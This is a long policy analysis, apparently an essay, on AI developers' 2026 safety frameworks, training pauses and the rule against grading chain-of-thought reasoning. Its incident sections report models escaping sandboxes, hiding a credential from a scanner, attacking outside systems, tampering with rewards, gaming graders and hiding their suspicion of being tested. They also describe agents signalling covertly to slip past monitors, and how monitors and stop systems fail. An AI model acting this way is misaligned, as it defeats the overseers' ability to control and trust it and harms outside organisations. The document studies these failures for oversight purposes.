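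Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the fourfold rule with regular Risk Reports and separate analyses of some models. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models.

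A new technique therefore triggers a separate analysis only if Anthropic judges that it has produced a much more capable or more dangerous model. The old rule was crude, but it left engineers less room for judgement. Under the new rule, a method that taught a model to hide its intentions would trigger an analysis only if someone noticed the effect.

OpenAI's rule has a similar weakness. Its framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as distilled models and small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But models distilled or fine-tuned from one already judged to be below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Staff must have some reason to suspect a large increase before the rule requires the tests that would confirm it. The six-step plan would still trigger testing because it produces a new frontier model, but an inexpensive update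 between major releases might not.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed this self-imposed condition on training.

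Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

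Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, unless it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

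These conditions leave out an obvious case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. They also depend on the term "highly capable", which refers only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but could not automate research, neither promise would apply. Anthropic would still have to maintain protections against misuse, and it could choose to pause. In April it clarified that it remains free to do so, and in the current text it promises to "strongly consider" a pause in other situations.

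Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments, but noted that it had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the old policy was clearly written as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

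Karnofsky is right that the old pledge could be changed, but the commenter has the better argument about the effect of the change. Before February, Anthropic would have had to amend its policy publicly before it could train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Now it can do so without an amendment if it is in a close race with a careless rival. A supporter could fairly reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure gave false comfort, and that a conditional promise is more honest. But a company that expects to keep an unconditional promise has a stronger reason to prepare its safeguards early.

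OpenAI's framework also makes an exception for competition, but a narrower one. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The exception applies only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic removed its general promise in advance.

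### Automated AI research and step 6

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. At this level, the company's framework requires only stronger security. The Critical threshold is either a research agent better than any human scientist or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3 in only four weeks. The promise to halt development applies at the Critical threshold.

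Anthropic also has two tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second test is met if the pace at which AI systems' overall capabilities improve doubles, giving two years of progress in one, and the speedup plausibly comes largely from automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, or ninefold together (3 × 3), so doubling the pace would mean growth of about 81 times (9 × 9).

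In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. If a chip shortage slowed progress just as AI agents took over much of the research, the agents might be doing work that hundreds of people used to do, but the second test would not detect this. That makes sense if the only danger is runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect.

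Step 6, in which AI agents design the next training run, would probably not cross either company's top threshold by itself. An agent can choose the data, tasks and graders for one run without replacing every researcher or doubling the pace of progress. Even without speeding up progress, it could pass its own flaws on to the next model or deliberately sabotage it.

Anthropic addresses this danger with a separate sabotage threshold, which specifically mentions AI systems that manipulate their successors' training. That threshold seems more likely to cover step 6. A developer following Anthropic's policy would have to describe its agents' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report. Risk Reports must always cover internal models that carry out "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy would require the developer to stop using the agents only if one of the two promises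 to delay applied.

The thresholds for AI research are also hard to measure. In February, two weeks before it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. It wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. OpenAI's test requires several months of accelerated progress, so much of the acceleration would happen before anyone could confirm it.

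In September, OpenAI went beyond its thresholds and directly addressed fully autonomous self-improvement. It said this was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely," as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This comes close to a condition on step 6. However, because the statement covers only "fully" autonomous self-improvement, a developer could still proceed by keeping one person in charge of approving the agents' plans.

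### How much it costs to rewrite a framework

The record supports the objection that a developer can change its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under one of its security standards, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI was rewriting its rules for Critical models when the first such model arrived.

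Anthropic has to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. Its board must approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Some revisions have made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, for example, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Critics of the February change could compare the old and new texts, but Anthropic did not restore the pledge.

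California penalises large developers for breaking their published frameworks, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, puts its commitments under that law in a separate document, so the law may not cover its Responsible Scaling Policy. California's older law on unfair and fraudulent business practices could apply more broadly. In its suit against OpenAI, the state alleges that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press. If a court agreed, a developer could be liable for promises in earlier versions of its policy. OpenAI disputes the suit. A ruling against the company might also lead other developers to promise less.

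The EU's Code of Practice may do more to preserve the substance of the pledge Anthropic removed from its own policy. The Code sets a similar condition on further development, and Anthropic, as a signatory, can't amend it alone. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the condition is weaker than the similar wording suggests.

The effect of reputation is harder to assess. Anthropic's pledge lasted almost two and a half years, and in that time the company published tests and prepared safeguards that it might otherwise have put off. Yet the pledge apparently never forced it to stop a training run, and the company dropped it while the situation it feared was still hypothetical. Public criticism can make a developer explain a change and perhaps delay it, but there is little evidence that criticism can keep a rule in place once the developer thinks the rule would make it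 lose the lead. Of the limits discussed so far, company frameworks most support the "no lasting limits" version of the claim.

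## Internal review and the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training in 2026. No court or regulator ordered them to, and a safety framework clearly called for a slowdown in only one case. People inside the companies made most of these decisions using their own judgement.

### Who can stop a training run

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overrule the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. This review is too slow to stop an agent that is breaking out of a sandbox, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a faster procedure. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within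 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. The company did not explain who may then restart it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under its 2025 policy, high-risk cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has powers over reviews and directors, but these do not let it stop training directly.

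Staff who review RL environments have much of the day-to-day control over training at Anthropic. An environment combines tasks, tools and a grader, and a large run uses many of them. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each one stays in. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers had sometimes dismissed these warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

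Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires one or more corporate councils to review and approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. It suggests two councils within Google DeepMind and one at Google, but does not appear to specify which would prevail if they disagreed. Google does not appear to have announced a training pause of its own, so there is no public example of how the councils use their authority.

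### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The first pause of the summer affected the use of a model rather than its training. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, that it had cut off its staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had got around its sandbox to post work on a public website and had disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted, but it had restored access several weeks before publishing the post.

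Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that analyzes the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that look harmless individually can together amount to a break-in. The monitor can pause a session until the user has checked it.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier cases with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one case that rating depended partly on luck, because a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine timed out before it could run.

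### The August halt and its costs

OpenAI's monitoring at this time focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, and did not cover every evaluation or training run where a model used tools. In July, agents in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from generating output in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

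OpenAI also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. It announced this on 18 August, apparently after the two weeks had ended. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was evidence that Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. This is the only case in which a published framework slowed training because of what a model could do, before the model was known to have harmed anyone.

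OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The new requirements had three parts, the first of which was isolation. Workloads that run model-written code now need stronger sandboxes, and OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest version applies to Astra and all cybersecurity work.

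The second was wider monitoring, which OpenAI now requires for all RL and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger systems that need more computation, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation that monitored models use to generate output.

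The third part comes closest to changing a training technique. OpenAI now applies its alignment training at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. Its reward models now penalise unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task. The company also trains models to be more honest about their actions and to exploit fewer weaknesses in their graders.

OpenAI later tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI itself designed the test after a known failure, and the two models differ in more than their alignment training.

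OpenAI said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computation used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delays, which may well have cost more.

### The September pause

The August procedure failed about a month later. A research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions on its training sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped the run manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

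OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites, and early reports such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the two. OpenAI later said the sandbox escape had triggered the pause. The company expected to need more pauses as new problems emerged, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

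OpenAI resumed RL on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its research environment. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. It also gave the limited assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

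Since the restart, frontier training has taken place without live internet access, a new restriction that OpenAI disclosed in October. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents still use browsers and other tools, but in an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages. Even there, the attacking agents had found a way to signal to each other by changing the data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI added checks for this kind of collaboration.

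In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identity number, and before generating output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Staff or a monitor must still decide to stop a job, but at most 35 seconds after they order it, the model can produce nothing more for that job. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses permission, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The system does not depend on a training run's own code to obey the order, so it directly addresses the September failure.

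### Anthropic's pauses

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused RL in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. That pause was probably already under way when Axios published.

Anthropic paused some training after discovering that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. It told Axios that it needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, and adapted it so that training would not encourage models to evade it. By 31 August most reinforcement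 learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

Anthropic also suspected that the training itself was part of the problem. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which a model could cheat or already had. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. A stronger sandbox can therefore contain the risk of using these environments but can't remove it, because the model learns to cheat and keeps doing so elsewhere.

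On 30 November, Anthropic announced a different kind of pause, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Dario Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

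Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The rule affects step 6 of the six-step plan, in which AI agents design the next training run. A developer that adopted the rule would have to wait two weeks before giving that job to its newest model, but on a plain reading it could keep using an older model in the meantime.

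By early December, nearly everything the two companies had stopped over the summer was running again. The long-horizon model was back in limited internal use, and OpenAI had restarted its large RL run and its frontier RL in general. Neither company appears to have said what happened to OpenAI's smaller experimental runs or Anthropic's unreviewed environments. The only major training known to be on hold was Anthropic's next round of pretraining.

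### Safety cases for training runs

In late September, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case for a frontier RL run. By November, according to Raj, it had a broader rule requiring staff to link every research job that uses a model as an agent to an approved safety case.

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments for deploying a system. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning it.

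The main claim of a safety case for step 5, RL on long agent tasks with network access, might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. That claim would rest on narrower ones, for example that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors will detect it if they try, and that staff can stop the run in time. Each of these needs evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks or a timed shutdown drill. In September, OpenAI's agent reached the internet and staff took two and a half hours to stop it, so the first and third of these claims would have been false.

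In its assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic reported testing whether its new tools would have caught them. Its live monitors caught them reliably, but one set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious case. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

Unlike the capability thresholds in company frameworks, the safety case rule applies to the training activity itself. An RL run that connects its agents to outside systems would be much harder to justify than an isolated one, even if both produced equally capable models. The rule does not cover every technique. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text does not use the model as an agent, so step 1 probably would not need a safety case.

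The main weakness of OpenAI's internal review is that the company both writes and approves the safety cases. Outsiders can't tell how often it rejects one, or whether a researcher whose safety case fails has to change the training run or only the document.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. These evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether a company follows its own rules without relying on its reports. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that all three policies it compared already expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

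METR has since made the most visible progress at Anthropic. It agreed to investigate the incidents there for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. It can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic also agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices more generally, according to UNN. In November, METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

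METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, conducted a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

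These reviews show that outsiders can find things the companies missed. But an investigator who arrives after an incident can't object to a training plan before the run begins, and neither company appears to have given an evaluator the power to stop one. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require embedded evaluators and a risk assessment before each new training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, separately proposed that month a shared ceiling on capability until developers can monitor their models better. No company had agreed to it at the time, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

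### Did the pauses limit any technique?

The pauses mostly limited the conditions under which developers use RL. Both companies resumed RL on agent tasks within weeks, with better sandboxes and more monitoring. A condition could be expensive enough to work as a ban, but adding 20% to part of OpenAI's computing bill did not stop the company from using RL.

The exception is training with live internet access. OpenAI changed its method soon after an incident and gave safety as the reason, which is about the strongest evidence available that a rule altered a developer's choice. The change is narrow, because agents still learn to browse the web from stored pages. OpenAI also describes it as temporary, until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would be.

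Reviewers also removed individual environments, which changes the rewards a model receives but not the training algorithm. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, partly because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and restored them only after its staff had fixed them. Removing and fixing these environments probably affected what the models learned more than a two-week halt did.

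The April freeze came months before anyone knew of the incidents, and developers intervened early in other cases too. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to a nonexistent "reviewer" and was piling caveats onto its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. OpenAI slowed Astra before release and, in September, dropped plans to release its successor after poor results in safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal as cited by Exame.

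The summer's pauses, by contrast, all began after a model had already gained access it should not have had. Anthropic took the longest to notice. One of its models broke into other organisations' systems in January, but the company found out only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

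The companies seem to be better at noticing that a model is learning to cheat than at predicting what an agent can reach. Reward hacking leaves traces in training data that reviewers already read, whereas a sandbox can look secure until an agent finds a way out. If that is right, internal review will probably improve flawed graders before they do much damage, but discover many containment failures only when they happen.

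### What step 5 would require

Under OpenAI's current rules, the invented developer could run most of step 5, but it would need an approved safety case, an isolated environment, continuous monitoring and a way to stop the run quickly. It could not connect its agents to the live internet, so they would practise on stored pages. This may teach them less about tasks such as making a booking, where a real website responds to the agent's actions. OpenAI says frontier training does not need live access.

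Anthropic's published rules are less definite about live internet access in training, which the company does not appear to have ruled out altogether. Its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, and during the April overhaul it required staff to recertify every repaired environment before using it in another run.

None of this binds a developer that has not adopted similar rules. Without such a policy, the invented company could connect its agents to the internet on the first day of training, and only its own staff could object before the run began.

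## The rule against grading a model's written reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not reward a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. This is one of the few rules in AI development that apply to a specific training technique. No law requires it, and each company can change it or make exceptions. Both companies have accidentally broken it while training models they later released.

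### What the grader sees

In RL, the training software normally removes the chain of thought before passing an attempt to the grader. The grader receives the task, the model's final answer and, for agent tasks, a record of the model's actions, such as the files it edited. Training still changes the reasoning, because the algorithm adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt, including the reasoning tokens. But a consistent grader gives two attempts with the same answer and actions the same score, even if their reasoning differs.

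Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in all 16 of its attempts, and each attempt scores 1. Under GRPO, equal scores provide no training signal. But if the grader also reads the reasoning, it might take 0.1 off one attempt because the model wrote that it was guessing. The average then falls to 0.99375, so that attempt counts as −0.09375 and each of the others as +0.00625. The model becomes less likely to write that it is guessing, even though all its answers were equally good. The standard form of GRPO also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns −0.09375 into about −3.9. A small deduction can therefore have a large effect when the scores are otherwise equal.

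A model trained in this way may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing.

Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch problems. In an early study, OpenAI had a monitor read a model's reasoning, actions and outputs while the model learned to repair code until a set of tests passed. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. Investigators also use the reasoning after an accident. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. The model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, so Anthropic treated the case as recklessness and disregard of evidence. If graders had rewarded the model for innocent-looking reasoning, the investigators would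 have learned much less from those statements.

### How the rule spread

OpenAI was the first large developer to make public assurances about this. In 2025, it told the evaluators at METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. This was narrower than a promise not to grade reasoning, since a developer could grade it for clarity, for example, without meaning to hide anything. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described a broader commitment to "not applying optimization pressure directly" to the chains of thought of its frontier models. That wording would still allow training that changes the reasoning indirectly.

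For most of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not say whether they graded their models' written reasoning. Anthropic addressed the subject late that year in the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Haiku 4.5, but apparently not in the card for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. By 2026, it said it did not train against monitoring of a model's reasoning or internal activations, apart from some exceptions that it listed.

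In January 2026, the rule became an industry recommendation. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on safety, advises developers: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs [chains of thought] to 'look nice.'" It also asks them to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results where appropriate, and consider giving up a small gain in capability if it would make the reasoning much harder to read.

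"All else equal" makes this a preference that other considerations can override, and the Forum gives process supervision as a possible example. In process supervision, a grader scores the individual steps of a model's reasoning, so a model that reaches the right answer through a bad step receives less reward. This could make models safer, but it may require grading the chain of thought. The Forum accepts that future research might favour process supervision even if it somewhat reduces monitorability. A developer could therefore carry out step 3 of the six-step plan, RL with a grader that reads the reasoning, and still claim to have followed the recommendation.

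The Forum also declined to recommend that developers publish raw reasoning. It argues that a company whose customers can read all of a model's reasoning will want to tidy it up. This concern is reasonable, but outsiders who never see the reasoning can't notice when it changes.

Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have published their own rules. Google belongs to the Forum, so the recommendation is its closest thing to a public position. xAI does not appear to be a member.

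### Anthropic's accidents

In its alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. In some cases the code included preference models, which score answers by predicting what people would prefer. The error affected only tasks in which the model operates a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology and mathematics. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

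Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to keep information out of what it writes. In one reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer, so the model was not relying on a hidden meaning in the exact wording. But a paraphrase can't restore what the model left out, and mathematics was not the area where worrying thoughts were most likely to come up.

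Other results were less reassuring. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling what its reasoning reveals, though it was still weak at this. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that read the model's internal activity indicated that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Nobody has shown that the grading error caused either result.

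Anthropic had made similar errors before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate one in Opus 4.6, which exposed the model's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

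Redwood mainly criticises Anthropic's procedures. After the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had good reason to check all its environments for the same fault, but it still missed a much larger error. Such mistakes become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI agents, which may miss problems that nobody tests for. In Anthropic's defence, it had never relied much on readable reasoning to argue that its models were safe, and Redwood concedes that Anthropic probably takes more care over the safeguards it does rely on.

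### OpenAI's accident and Redwood's review

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a model's written reasoning is graded, and ran it over past training. It found that graders had read the reasoning during part of the RL for some recent models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had restated its commitment not to grade reasoning in the same post that announced new reasoning measurements for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

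OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little damage. It found no easily measured difference in the affected graders' scores when they could read the reasoning, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the measure unaffected, but it did not repeat this expensive check for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also described experiments in which grading the reasoning did not change various properties of that reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models had.

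The reviewer at Redwood Research, which saw an early draft, mostly agreed. He wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large effect on monitorability unlikely, because one should have shown up in both measurements.

A weak but consistent effect is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time, which the reviewer thought plausible, this comparison can't detect a change in 1% of scores. Whether 1% matters depends on the size of the training run. The reviewer guessed that the run may have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the reasoning could have changed the scores of attempts containing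 up to 1.5 billion tokens (10^13 × 1.5% × 1%). OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

The reviewer also described a case that both of OpenAI's measurements could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts per million (1.5% × 0.1%; the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so average monitorability would not change. Monitors would probably still catch the model in a harmful act, because its reasoning about the act would be intact. But its developers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with its goals, and might pass the problem on to later models trained on its outputs. The reviewer put the chance that something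 like this had happened at roughly 3%.

OpenAI staff told him they thought his example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Several other reassurances in the company's post depended on unpublished evidence. OpenAI added answers to his most important questions before publishing, but he thought the post would still not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting favourable results. A very helpful figure would be the average change in reward when a grader can see the reasoning, relative to the normal variation in rewards.

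### How many samples an audit needs

Both companies broke the rule accidentally, so its value depends on how reliably a developer can find such mistakes. Redwood Research suggested a simple audit in which a person looks at 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received.

If a fault affects a share p of episodes, a random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

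$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Applied to the three errors with known sizes, the formula gives very different results:

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% (upper limit) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Someone reading for an afternoon would almost certainly have found the error in Mythos Preview. Redwood estimated that noticing the same error in the earlier models would have taken someone a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable procedure would have taken a couple of weeks, though it called its account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. Nearly every audit of this size would have missed the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

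The formula assumes that the inspector recognises the fault, but an inspector who hasn't been told that graders shouldn't see the reasoning may miss it. It also assumes a representative sample, which a developer may not have before the first large run with a new set of environments.

Random sampling is also inefficient when the fault is in the code of a particular environment, as it was in Mythos Preview. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, and one of them, which supplies 0.01% of the episodes, always shows the reasoning to its grader. Inspecting one episode from each environment would be certain to find the fault within 1,000 samples, while random sampling would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it.

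Software can do most of this work. Redwood proposed changing only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and running the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is using the reasoning. This test could miss a grader that receives the reasoning but whose scores rarely depend on it, so a developer would also want to check the grader's input directly.

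Only someone with access to the training system can run these checks. Outsiders learned of the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies chose to disclose them. A developer that never checked, or that found errors and didn't disclose them, would appear to have a better record than either company.

### Fine-tuning and spillover

A developer can obey the rule throughout RL and still shape the model's reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic listed one such practice as an exception to its own rule. It fine-tuned Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier Claude models, and some of the filters that selected those transcripts had access to the reasoning. The same loophole would weaken a law against grading reasoning in RL.

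Training on unfiltered transcripts can also pass a model's habits to later models. Anthropic trained its early reasoning models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models learned from those models' transcripts, and the models after them learned from theirs, so Mythos Preview may have inherited part of the effect without any grader reading its reasoning. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI also fine-tunes some models on the outputs of earlier ones. If the accident with GPT-5.4 Thinking did teach the model to leave something out, correcting the graders would not remove that habit from its successors.

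Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that supervised fine-tuning drives the safety properties of its Gemini models, which they tested with measures such as how often a model cheats on a programming task. If reasoning habits also form during supervised fine-tuning, a rule that covers only RL applies after much of the important training is over.

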